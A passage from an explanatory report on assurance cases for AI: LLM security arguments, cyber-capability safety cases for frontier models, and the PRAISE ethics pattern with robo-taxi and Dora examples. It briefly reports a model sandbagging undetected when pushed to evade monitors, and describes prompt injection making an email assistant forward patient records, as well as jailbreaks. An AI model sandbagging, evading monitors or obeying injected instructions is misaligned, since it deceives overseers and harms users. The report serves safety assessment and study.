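RISCS (2024), a British research institute for the human side of cyber security, describes a separate UK scheme called Principles Based Assurance, a new model for product security that bases decisions on explicit, goal-based assurance arguments. Developers will choose whether to commission reports under the scheme, and customers whether to ask for them. An AI company could use the principles in the code of practice as claims in such an argument. A customer buying a sign reader could then ask to see what supports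 D4, including how many images somebody checked.

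## Security arguments for language models

Much of the argument about the sign reader does not apply to a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind a chatbot. The sign reader gives one of a few dozen answers, and anyone who looks at the photograph can usually tell whether the answer is right. An LLM accepts any text and can reply with any text.

Nobody can check a claim like "the model never gives harmful answers" against a short specification. Proofs of local robustness cover inputs close to a sample, but similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a request, and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. Often there is also no single correct answer. A website's owner and an intruder could use identical words to ask a model to look for flaws in the login page, and only the owner should get help. *A Content-Based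 Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore rejects simple rules that refuse requests by topic.

New attacks also keep appearing. One recent jailbreak (a way to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) spread a request over several messages, and engineers who had defended against single-message attacks had to redesign their defences. Software engineers can look up known flaws in a public catalogue, but LLM engineers had nothing comparable in 2024, according to *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024). Knowledge of attacks was scattered across preprints, code and individuals' memories.

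### Six layers

The same group, from fortiss and IBM Research, builds its security cases around layers of defence. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) count any input that may lead to unintended output as an attack, whatever the user's motive. They expect some attacks to succeed, so their argument is largely about what happens after one does.

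| Layer | Examples of defences |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the user submits a prompt | Access controls, length limits, warnings |
| 2. Between the prompt and the model | Filters, instructions to the model |
| 3. Inside the model | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 4. Between the model and the user | Output filters, human review |
| 5. After the user has the output | Tools for checking it, isolated test environments |
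| 6. Above the other five | Measuring the defences, investigating incidents, reporting |

The assurance case belongs to the sixth layer, where developers use it to decide when a defence needs replacing.

Layered defences help less against a persistent attacker than they seem to. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, and someone who tries 100 different attacks has about a 63% chance that at least one works. The filters may also share weaknesses. For example, two filters trained mostly on English could both miss a request in a less common language.

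### A case for translating code

One of their two examples is a system that translates programs from one programming language to another. The main path through the argument is:

- G0: The AI system is robust to adversarial attacks.
- G1: It is resilient in every programming language it supports. *Context C1.1: a translation should preserve what the code does.*
- S1: Argue over programming contexts, with defences for every task.
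- Sn1.1: Tests that the translated code works and has the right structure.
- Sn1.2: Checks of the translated code for common vulnerabilities, using custom libraries.
- CC1.5.5 (a counterclaim): Attackers may switch context or use complex edge cases that the defences miss.

Sn1.1 is unusually good evidence for a language model because a tester can run the original and translated code on the same inputs and compare the results, which is not possible with a chatbot's advice.

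Sn1.1 and Sn1.2 can conflict. If the original program has a security flaw, a faithful translation has the same flaw, so it satisfies Sn1.1 but not Sn1.2. In their ontology paper, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest giving the user the translation with a warning and a suggested fix. Their toy example is a C++ function for calculating factorials, which the model translates into Python. An ordinary 32-bit integer in C++ overflows at 13!, while Python's integers are limited only by available memory. Anyone who enters a very large number could therefore tie up a server running the Python version, unless the programmer limits the input.

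CC1.5.5 is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues respond to it only by calling for better detection, so an assessor shouldn't accept G0 yet. The researchers want developers to add defeaters for whatever the tests don't cover as users submit new kinds of code.

Defeaters can also be legal. A developer might argue that the system complies with the law because a later layer has caught every harmful output so far. The paper leaves open whether a regulator could treat repeated near misses as proof of poor risk management. If so, the record of caught outputs would weaken the claim of legal compliance, even though it supports the technical claim.

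### Storing attacks and claims together

A diagram doesn't update itself when somebody discovers an attack. The ontology version is meant to help with this. An ontology here is a set of defined concepts and relations in a form that software can search. It stores facts as three-part statements, which might look like this in plain English:

- Attack 1 – works on – LLaMA-2-7B-chat.
- Attack 1 – has success rate – 0.5.
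- Attack 1 – uses – Chinese characters.
- Filter 3 – screens – Chinese characters.
- Filter 3 – supports – the claim that the system resists character-based attacks.

If new experiments raise the success rate to 0.9, an engineer changes one number. A query can then follow the links from the attack to the filter and on to every claim that depends on the filter. To handle a new attack, the engineer adds it and its links, then runs the same query.

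*Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to test possible replacement detectors. The system runs past prompts through detectors that aren't in use and compares the results with those of the current detectors. The developer then decides whether to switch.

A query can find only the links that somebody has entered. A familiar kind of attack will lead to the right claims, but a new kind may have no links, and the query will then return nothing. The engineer could mistake the empty result for a sign that the attack affects none of the claims. Researchers also measured each stored success rate on a particular model, so a rate of 0.5 on LLaMA-2 is weak evidence about a newer model. The group acknowledges that people have to write the arguments and ontologies by hand. Its early prototype used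 GPT-2, which was already five years old, and the group had not yet carried out the evaluation.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, found 23 duties in the Act that bear on safety, cybersecurity or robustness. In their paraphrase, the most relevant are:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
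|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | Providers of high-risk systems | Achieve an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity |
| 15(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Take measures against adversarial and poisoning attacks |
| 55(1) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Ensure cybersecurity and carry out adversarial tests |
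| 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents and investigate their causes |

Once the high-risk duties apply, they will cover a company that builds a language model into a system for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications. A language model isn't high-risk in itself.

The group starts an argument from Article 15(5) of the Act and works down to particular defences. Its example concerns prompts with unusual combinations of characters, which can make some models swear or reveal hidden instructions. The developer begins with a simple filter, adjusts it after experiments and eventually retrains the model. The ontology links Article 15(5) to the claim, the defence and the test data, so an auditor can trace a filter back to the law that requires it.

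The published excerpt is about prompts, but Article 15(5) also covers poisoning. No prompt filter can undo poisoned training data, so a complete argument would also need a branch on poisoning, like the one about poisoned road signs.

The word "appropriate" is harder to deal with. The group's list combines duties from the Act with requirements from research, including one that detectors keep catching more than a set share of attacks, but the Act doesn't specify that share. A developer can show that a filter catches 95% of known attacks and explain why that seems enough for this use, but a regulator may disagree. AMLAS had the same gap when it took the stop-sign detector's 95% requirement from the car's safety process.

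### Secure against attackers, or unable to help them?

The arguments so far concern attackers who make a model misbehave. A separate claim is that the model can't give attackers dangerous help against somebody else.

A hospital assistant that reads email can be attacked by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them, for example by forwarding patient records. The assistant needs no hacking skill for this, so a model too weak to help criminals can still be insecure. A model that ignores every hidden instruction may still be able to write a working attack for any user who asks.

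Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't establish the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted indirect prompt injection on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success against the predecessor and about 330 against Astra. Astra is much more secure by this measure, but it is also the first model that OpenAI rates at its highest level of cyber capability.

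A jailbreak gives an attacker nothing dangerous if the model has no dangerous skills. Otherwise, the claim that the model won't help attackers depends on how well its safeguards withstand attack.

### The inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute set out a safety argument for models that lack dangerous skills. They define inability as being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from control, where existing safeguards prevent the model from doing it, and trustworthiness, where the model could do it but reliably won't.

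Their template uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence. One path through it, in shortened form, is:

- C1.1: The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
- C2.1: It poses none through conventional attacks. *(A separate claim about novel attacks relies on monitoring and an emergency plan.)*
- C3.1: It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
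- C4.1 and C4.2: A non-expert using the system scores below an apprentice on two sets of test tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
- C6.1 onwards: This holds in each way of running the tests.
- C7.1: The test results.

C3.1 is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Developers are supposed to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with difficult ones. That inference is doubtful, because an expert may get useful help from an incomplete answer that a novice couldn't use.

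The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises that stand in for real attacks. The solver has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice system. A computer can mark the exercises, but someone has to show that success in them predicts success against a real power station. Developers can let an AI agent attempt the tasks alone, let a human guide it, or compare how people perform with and without the model.

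Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks unaided and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts reach 25% with the model, C4.1 and C4.2 hold, although the model has more than doubled their success. The definition of uplift also ignores volume, so a model that let one apprentice attack a thousand targets at once would pass. Goemans and colleagues list larger-scale and more frequent attacks as a subject for further work. (They also attach defeaters to many of the steps.)

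A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers got the model to do its best. Refusals can hide ability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but OpenAI puts its score at 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer.

### After the models became able

The template suited the models of 2024. In July 2025, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its model still reached none of the company's critical capability levels, though it had become markedly better at helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI then reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for one of its models in August 2025 to 76% for another in November.

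For a while the inability argument still held at a higher threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" but not "Critical" because it couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

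OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag tests because they had become saturated. Its experts instead had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and it broke into both. The outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer could have used that result to continue making the inability argument, but OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating when it released the model in September.

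In the terms of Goemans and colleagues, OpenAI had moved from inability to control. Its system card is a report, not a drawn assurance case, but its main claims and evidence can go in a table:

| Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| The model refuses most requests for dangerous cyber help | It refused 91.5% of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% |
| Monitors block dangerous answers that it doesn't refuse | Tests on difficult conversations |
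| A jailbreak that works for many tasks is hard to find | Four private testing organisations found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| People who keep trying lose access | A description of how OpenAI restricts and bans accounts |
| Only vetted users get more help | A description of identity and security checks |

Part of the evidence for the third claim is that testers failed even though they could see which safeguard had blocked them. Ordinary attackers cannot see this, so the testers' failure is stronger evidence than an outsider's would be. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. It expects that some universal jailbreaks exist and aims to make them hard to find.

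Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit when the standard safeguards were on, and 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The last claim in the table is therefore important, because the safety of the release depends partly on whether a criminal can pass the vetting or steal a defender's account.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Claude models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. With the earlier Fable 5, classifiers detected cyber work and passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could report that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This looks like an inability argument, but it holds only while the classifiers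 work.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted US export controls, and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. How much protection this gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who loses access after five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% after 100 attempts. Removing access after repeated attempts therefore supports the claim that the classifier protects the model, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

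Evaluators have begun to measure models' safeguards as well as their skills. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. Its testers found that some companies had hardened defences while others' could be broken quickly and cheaply, so an attacker can try another model if one refuses. *CyberDualEval* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much of the remaining work towards an attack it would save. It also counts refusals of legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

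*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to safety cases for the most capable models. Its case study covers deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' aims) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't replace the 2024 template for cybersecurity.

Cyber cases now also have to consider a model that attacks on its own initiative, which Goemans and colleagues left to later research. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of such attacks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI still uses an inability argument to place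 Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that argument requires Astra's low scores to reflect its actual ability.

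## An argument pattern for ethical acceptability

People can have good reasons to object to a driverless taxi even if it is safe and secure. It might put the city's taxi drivers out of work, film everyone it passes or have no room for a wheelchair. A safety case could list some of these problems as hazards, but it would not cover whether the people who suffer them get anything in return.

PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance, is an argument pattern for this wider question. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) presents the pattern in GSN and applies it to an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

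The pattern's top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Under the pattern's definition, this is true if "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it" in that context.

The definition comes from the social-contract tradition in moral philosophy, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon. He argues that people should live by terms that nobody could reasonably refuse, provided that everyone is looking for terms the others could accept too. The claim can therefore hold even if some people complain. A taxi company that objects only because it wants to keep its monopoly has no reasonable objection in this sense. A wheelchair user probably has one if the new service drives the only taxis with ramps out of business.

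### Justice at the top

Four of the principles in PRAISE come from biomedical ethics, where doctors and ethics committees have used them for decades. Porter and colleagues add transparency as a supporting principle. In shortened form, the pattern is:

- E1: For its intended purpose, the use of {system} is ethically acceptable in {context}.
- J1 (justice): The distribution of benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy is equitable across all affected groups.
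- B1 (beneficence): The use of {system} benefits the identified groups.
- N1 (non-maleficence): It does not cause unjustified harm to the identified groups.
- H1 (human autonomy): It does not unduly constrain the autonomy of the people closest to it.
- T1 (transparency): People have the information they need to judge the other claims.

J1 is directly beneath E1, and B1, N1 and H1 support J1. T1 supports all of them. Because of this order, a system with large total benefits can still fail if the wrong people bear the burdens.

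A user of the pattern would work from the bottom up. The arguments for B1, N1 and H1 each produce a table, which Porter and colleagues call a matrix. One table lists benefits, one lists the risks that remain after safeguards, and one lists constraints on autonomy. The user then considers the three tables together in the argument for J1.

### Who gains and who is at risk

For each benefit to each group, the case has to show what kind of benefit it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and that somebody will keep checking that the group receives it. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". For the robo-taxis, a trial could show whether people with poor access to transport travel more, interviews could show how much they care about this, and regular measurements could show whether the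 air has become cleaner.

The argument for N1 has the same structure, with hazards in place of benefits and severity in place of importance. It covers physical injury, where evidence from AMLAS can be used, as well as anxiety, invasion of privacy, discrimination, lost income and environmental damage. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that engineers don't yet have agreed ways to measure most of the non-physical harms, or agreed thresholds for how much is tolerable.

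The italicized entries in this table are illustrative additions, and the rest come from Porter and colleagues. Porter and colleagues list the developer and the operator separately, and group the taxi drivers with the pedestrians and residents.

| Affected group | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, *being stranded if the service shuts down* |
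| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, bias against people missing from the training data; for poorer residents, a longer trip to reach affordable transport |
| Taxi drivers | *Safer roads to work on* | Loss of their jobs |
| Workers who develop, build and run the cars | Economic benefits | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Financial gains | Financial, legal and reputational damage |
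| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | *Blame for accidents, dependence on one company* |

N1 can't be fully established on its own. Porter and colleagues explain that a risk of harm may be justified because it is small, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding. The last two reasons require comparing risks with benefits, which happens only in the argument for J1. N1 is supposed to support J1, but it also depends partly on J1. An author can avoid this circularity by using N1 to show that the developers have reduced each hazard as far as they can, and addressing whether the remaining risk is justified under J1.

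The table could also include the people who mined the minerals in the cars, the people who labelled the images their software learned from, perhaps for very low pay, and people not yet born whom the cars' emissions may affect. Porter and colleagues ask how far up the supply chain and into the future a case should go, but leave the question open. They say that narrowing the scope keeps the work manageable, but warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

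### Control over the taxi

H1 applies to a smaller set of people, those in the immediate vicinity of the system and perhaps some of the workers who make it. In the robo-taxi example these are passengers, other road users (including taxi drivers), pedestrians, residents and directly affected workers. The pattern divides H1 into five claims:

- The system does not unduly nudge or coerce these people.
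- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to the features of a situation that they would want it to respond to.
- They can give or refuse informed consent.
- They can physically stop or avoid it if it goes wrong.

The third claim is the least familiar. Porter and colleagues give the example of a passenger alone at night who wouldn't want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. A routing program based only on distance and empty seats would pick the party up. While the design can still change, developers have to ask people what they want the car to take into account. For the fifth claim to hold, people need the time, knowledge and skill to use a stop button, as well as the button itself.

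Consent is the hardest of the five to support, because pedestrians can't refuse the way passengers can, by not booking a taxi. Porter and colleagues think a trusted and trustworthy regulator could consent on people's behalf. The evidence would then have to be about the regulator, for example whether it is independent of the taxi company and whether residents had any influence on its decision.

Transparency covers information about both the machine and the people who made it. For example, a self-driving taxi might alert a remote operator that bad weather is degrading its sensors and that it will stop unless a human takes over. If the taxis keep failing to hand over control at certain places, investigators also need to know who changed the training data and why. Porter and colleagues assess both kinds of information by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for helpful conversation, which call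 for the right amount of information, given truthfully, relevantly and clearly.

Transparency isn't a core principle in the argument pattern because it isn't always good. A company can bury something important under excessive detail, or use information about its customers against them.

### Sharing out benefits and risks

The weighing in J1 takes three steps. The first is to remove what Porter and colleagues call ethically problematic role combinations. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. Nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the developers can't remove these combinations, deploying the system as described would not be ethically acceptable.

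An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Say that robo-taxis save 100,000 passengers £50 a year each and cost 400 taxi drivers £8,000 a year each. The passengers gain £5 million and the drivers lose £3.2 million, so the service passes a cost-benefit test. It fails the first step of J1, because the drivers bear a heavy loss and get almost nothing in return. Compensating them in full would cost each passenger £32, leaving each passenger £18 better off. The drivers could accept that distribution, but only if somebody collects the money and pays it to them.

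The rule against bearing only risk is easy to satisfy on paper. The drivers in the table pass it because of the invented entry about safer roads. The rule about minimal benefits is what protects them, and it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as minimal.

Porter and colleagues adapted the idea of role combinations from Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). Hansson sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. PRAISE keeps the first two roles but replaces the decision-makers with people whose autonomy is at risk, so its first step has no rule about a group that makes the decision, collects the benefit and bears none of the risk. The managers of a robo-taxi company who live in another city would come close to being such a group. The imbalance might still come up later in the argument, but the pattern would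 be stronger if it restored Hansson's decision-maker role.

The second step is to check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a group may benefit from robo-taxis while disabled passengers can't get into them. This check can also reveal risks that an average hides. Suppose human drivers kill four pedestrians a year in the city and robo-taxis would kill two. If the robo-taxis are worse at recognising wheelchair users, the risk to wheelchair users could rise even though the overall risk to pedestrians has halved. Wheelchair users would then have a reasonable objection, which would be missed if the analysis had only a single row for "pedestrians".

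Even with the risk spread evenly, the two people killed by robo-taxis might have been safe with human drivers, because cameras and people make different mistakes. Before the service starts, nobody seems to have grounds for complaint because everyone's risk falls, but after the deaths two families do. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether reasonable objections should be judged by the risks people face or by the harm that results. PRAISE is framed in terms of tolerable risks to groups, which fits the first view better, but Porter and colleagues don't argue for that view.

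In the third step, specialists and representatives of the affected groups go through the three tables together. They use a procedure called reflective equilibrium, which is closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles, and practical facts such as cost and law, and propose changes until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. For the robo-taxis, Porter and colleagues imagine an agreement on these conditions:

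- The council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold.
- The city adapts the service area for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- Residents have a further say on whether the taxis unduly influence their daily behaviour.
- The developer and the operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Taxi drivers get adequate compensation, such as retraining or other work.

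These conditions are the most useful part of the example because an assessor can check whether the council published the data and whether the drivers got their retraining, even without knowing how to test whether a service is "equitable".

### Are these the right principles?

Porter and colleagues choose their principles partly because many people already endorse similar ones. Public and private bodies published more than 80 sets of AI principles between 2014 and 2019, and most of the recurring values fit under the four principles from medicine. Doctors' experience also suggests that people without training in philosophy can use these four.

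Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that this agreement is about words. Nobody opposes beneficence or sustainability, and the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can define such terms to suit a product it has already designed. PRAISE responds by requiring people who write assurance cases to define contested terms in writing and argue openly about conflicts between them. This doesn't stop a company from choosing a convenient definition, but it gives critics a specific part of the argument to challenge.

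Munn also calls AI principles isolated, because engineers ignore them, and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. He cites a study in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to what they did. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE can include detailed engineering work, such as checking where training data came from, and that regulators increasingly rely on principles. The first point is fairly convincing, since someone has to produce the evidence that a claim needs. The second was a forecast, and PRAISE itself is voluntary. The developer who writes the case also decides whether the rule against problematic role combinations requires the project to stop.

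Some philosophers also object that hard cases are unique and that people should judge each one by comparing it with clearer cases. Porter and colleagues answer that principles and comparisons can work together. For instance, a team writing an assurance case for a robo-taxi could look at what happened to taxi drivers when ride-hailing apps arrived. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* also finds shortcomings in using principles as the main guide to the ethics of medical AI, so the debate over principles continues even in medical ethics, where the four principles originated.

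PRAISE leaves out responsibility, which Porter and colleagues consider complex enough to need its own argument. That is a serious gap for a robo-taxi, because an injured pedestrian will want to know who has to answer for it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues have since taken up responsibility in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*.

Porter and colleagues say that their principles are neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical use. The concession is sensible, but it weakens the step from J1 to E1. If the principles aren't sufficient, a case could support every claim in the pattern and the system could still be unacceptable for a reason that none of those claims covers. An additional argument in the pattern supports only the claim that the principles are a plausible basis.

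### Comparing convenience with privacy

J1 requires people to compare things that have no common unit. The invented taxi figures were easy to compare because they were all in pounds. It is much harder to say how many minutes saved by passengers make up for one pedestrian's loss of privacy. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023), which applies PRAISE to a telephone service for hospital patients, calls this the problem of incommensurability and leaves it to future work. It is hard to compare even different benefits, such as a patient's better health and a doctor's improved skills.

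Scoring the entries in the tables can give a false impression of measurement without adding anything to the discussion. For example, a team might rate likelihood and importance from 1 to 5 and multiply them. If convenience gets 5 × 2 = 10 and loss of privacy gets 3 × 3 = 9, the service seems to be worth it. If one person then argues that privacy deserves a 4 for importance, its score becomes 12 and the service no longer seems to be worth it.

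PRAISE doesn't prescribe scores, and Porter and colleagues say it is neither an algorithm nor a checklist. They want authors to record their uncertainty in the tables and consider it when they deliberate. *Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2021), a chapter on health research regulation, argues that seeking objectivity in this kind of weighing is ultimately futile. If so, the argument for J1 is better written in prose that includes the disagreements.

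A GSN diagram can mislead in a similar way even without numbers, because the arrow between a claim and a proof looks the same as the arrow between a claim and the opinion of eight people. Porter and colleagues describe the support as defeasible, meaning that new considerations can overturn it, but a busy official who sees a complete tree may forget that. Safety engineers have had this problem with much firmer subject matter. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which reuses PRAISE within a larger argument, acknowledges that a safety case can degenerate into a paper exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. It also reports that industries adopted safety cases because the approach seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it worked.

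Still, most decisions about deploying AI involve the same moral judgements, and often nobody writes them down. If a diagram includes the claim "the drivers' loss is tolerable because of the retraining scheme", the drivers can at least see what to dispute.

### When the groups disagree

Sometimes no set of changes will satisfy everyone. The taxi drivers may want a ten-year delay that would make the service unprofitable. The definition of ethical acceptability then requires somebody to decide whether the drivers' objection is reasonable, and that person has a great deal of power over the result.

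Porter and colleagues don't want the most vocal and wealthiest participants to dominate the deliberation. Rawls proposed that people choose as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants could do this, and instead ask them to aim for a result they could justify to everyone affected. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on that aim.

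These are good precautions, but they don't resolve the deadlock. The pattern doesn't specify who chooses the ethicist, whether the ethicist can overrule anyone, or what happens if participants are evenly split on whether the drivers are being reasonable. If the developer pays the ethicist and writes up the meeting, the drivers have good reason to be suspicious.

Agreement at the meeting wouldn't prove E1 either, because E1 is about what people could reasonably reject. People can agree to an unfair arrangement because they are tired, badly informed or afraid of getting nothing, and they can reject a fair one out of self-interest. The minutes are therefore indirect evidence. They would be much more persuasive if they recorded each group's best objection, including any that the others overruled, and what changed in response. A group whose objection was overruled could then take it to a regulator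 or a court.

### Dora

The first real system assessed with PRAISE was Dora, an automated voice assistant that telephones patients, most commonly after cataract surgery. It asks about their symptoms and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. When Kaas and colleagues studied it, Dora was already in routine use in Britain's National Health Service, with contracts across 12 hospital trusts. Three of the study's six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

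Dora performed well on the usual measures. It flagged 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist would have flagged, and correctly cleared 86% of the others. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment. A cost study estimated savings of about £2,550 for 92 patients, or about £28 each.

A justice argument needs evidence about which patients the system fails, and these averages don't provide it. The 6% of patients whom Dora wrongly cleared might be a random mix, or they might mostly be people whose accents it transcribes badly. People who find the telephone difficult may also account for a disproportionate share of the 273 uncompleted calls.

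The team worked through the pattern in four workshops. These are some of the entries it produced:

| | Patients | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Convenience, consistent care, no travel costs | Less repetitive work, more time for work that needs their full training |
| Risks | Missed complications, bias, leaks of personal data | Burnout from seeing only difficult cases, fewer routine calls for trainees to learn from, unclear legal liability |
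| Constraints on autonomy | They may change how they speak; consent is only implied when they stay on the line | The hospital decides for them; they have little control once the calls begin |

The least expected results were about the clinicians. The team had assumed that taking routine calls away from them would help, but if Dora handles every easy case, their remaining work is harder. Clinicians also risk becoming what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. A doctor could get in trouble for following Dora's wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one, without ever having agreed to use Dora.

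Giving clinicians more control would reduce the benefits, because Dora can call 80 patients at the same time and no doctor can listen to all of those calls at once.

Patients who have a cognitive impairment or don't speak English can't use Dora, so they miss out on its convenience. But they may benefit indirectly from the clinicians' extra time, since the average wait for follow-up on one cataract pathway fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. J1 is meant for questions such as whether this indirect benefit is enough. The team's suggestions included letting patients choose a call from a human, giving them a number to ring, and having hospitals state who is responsible when something goes wrong.

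Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a problematic role combination, assuming that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue". J1 depends on this assumption, and they could not decide whether it was true. Clinicians in a public health service already follow many procedures they didn't choose, so it is debatable whether one more is undue. It is also debatable whether existing practice is the right standard, since a hospital that gave its staff very little say could then justify giving them none over Dora. The team concluded that several wider changes might be needed before no one could reasonably object.

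The pattern is meant to find out what affected people could reasonably reject, but the people best placed to answer that were missing from the team that first applied it. Half of the team came from the developer and half from the university that created the pattern. Kaas and colleagues describe their results as interim and list patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators among those they still needed to include.

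Porter and colleagues proposed three early signs that PRAISE works: people can complete a case, the case brings out issues that other methods miss, and the work leads to changes that make the system's effects fairer. The Dora evaluation provides some evidence for the second, because the risks to clinicians had received less attention before. It provides less for the third, because the paper reports only suggested changes. Nobody compared PRAISE with a simpler method, such as using the same four workshops to ask clinicians what worried them. In August 2026, the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* web page still listed Dora as the only evaluation, and it also expressed the hope that PRAISE could become a "gold standard".

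Two years after the Dora study, Habli and colleagues still saw a shortage of practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements that engineers can implement. They suggested adopting a method from work on a robot that helps disabled people dress at home. The robot watches the user, controls the heating, curtains and lights, and can call a support team. Its designers consult people from several disciplines and write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms as precise rules. Software can then help check the rules for conflicts.

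A care robot might have one rule to close the curtains before undressing the user and another to do what the user asks. These rules conflict if the user asks it to leave the curtains open. Software can find the conflict before the robot enters a home, but the designers and the user have to decide which rule takes priority.

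## Arguing for fairness, explainability and requirements stated by users

A PRAISE case has to cover everything that could make a system unacceptable to the people it affects. A team can start with a narrower claim, such as one about a single ethical property or the needs of one group of users. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists fairness and bias mitigation, responsibility and safety among the top-level goals of an assurance case. A narrower claim is easier to test, but someone first has to decide what "fair" or "explainable" means for the system.

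### Reflect, act, justify

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, offer a method for reaching that decision. They object that audits and similar checks tend to come too late, after the team has built the system. In their method, the team reflects on its ethical goals and the properties they require, acts to build those properties in, and justifies its claims with evidence from those actions. The team repeats this cycle from the first plans until it retires the model.

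Their example is a hospital tool that predicts, from arriving patients' symptoms and measurements, who is likely to get worse. In shortened form, part of the case would be:

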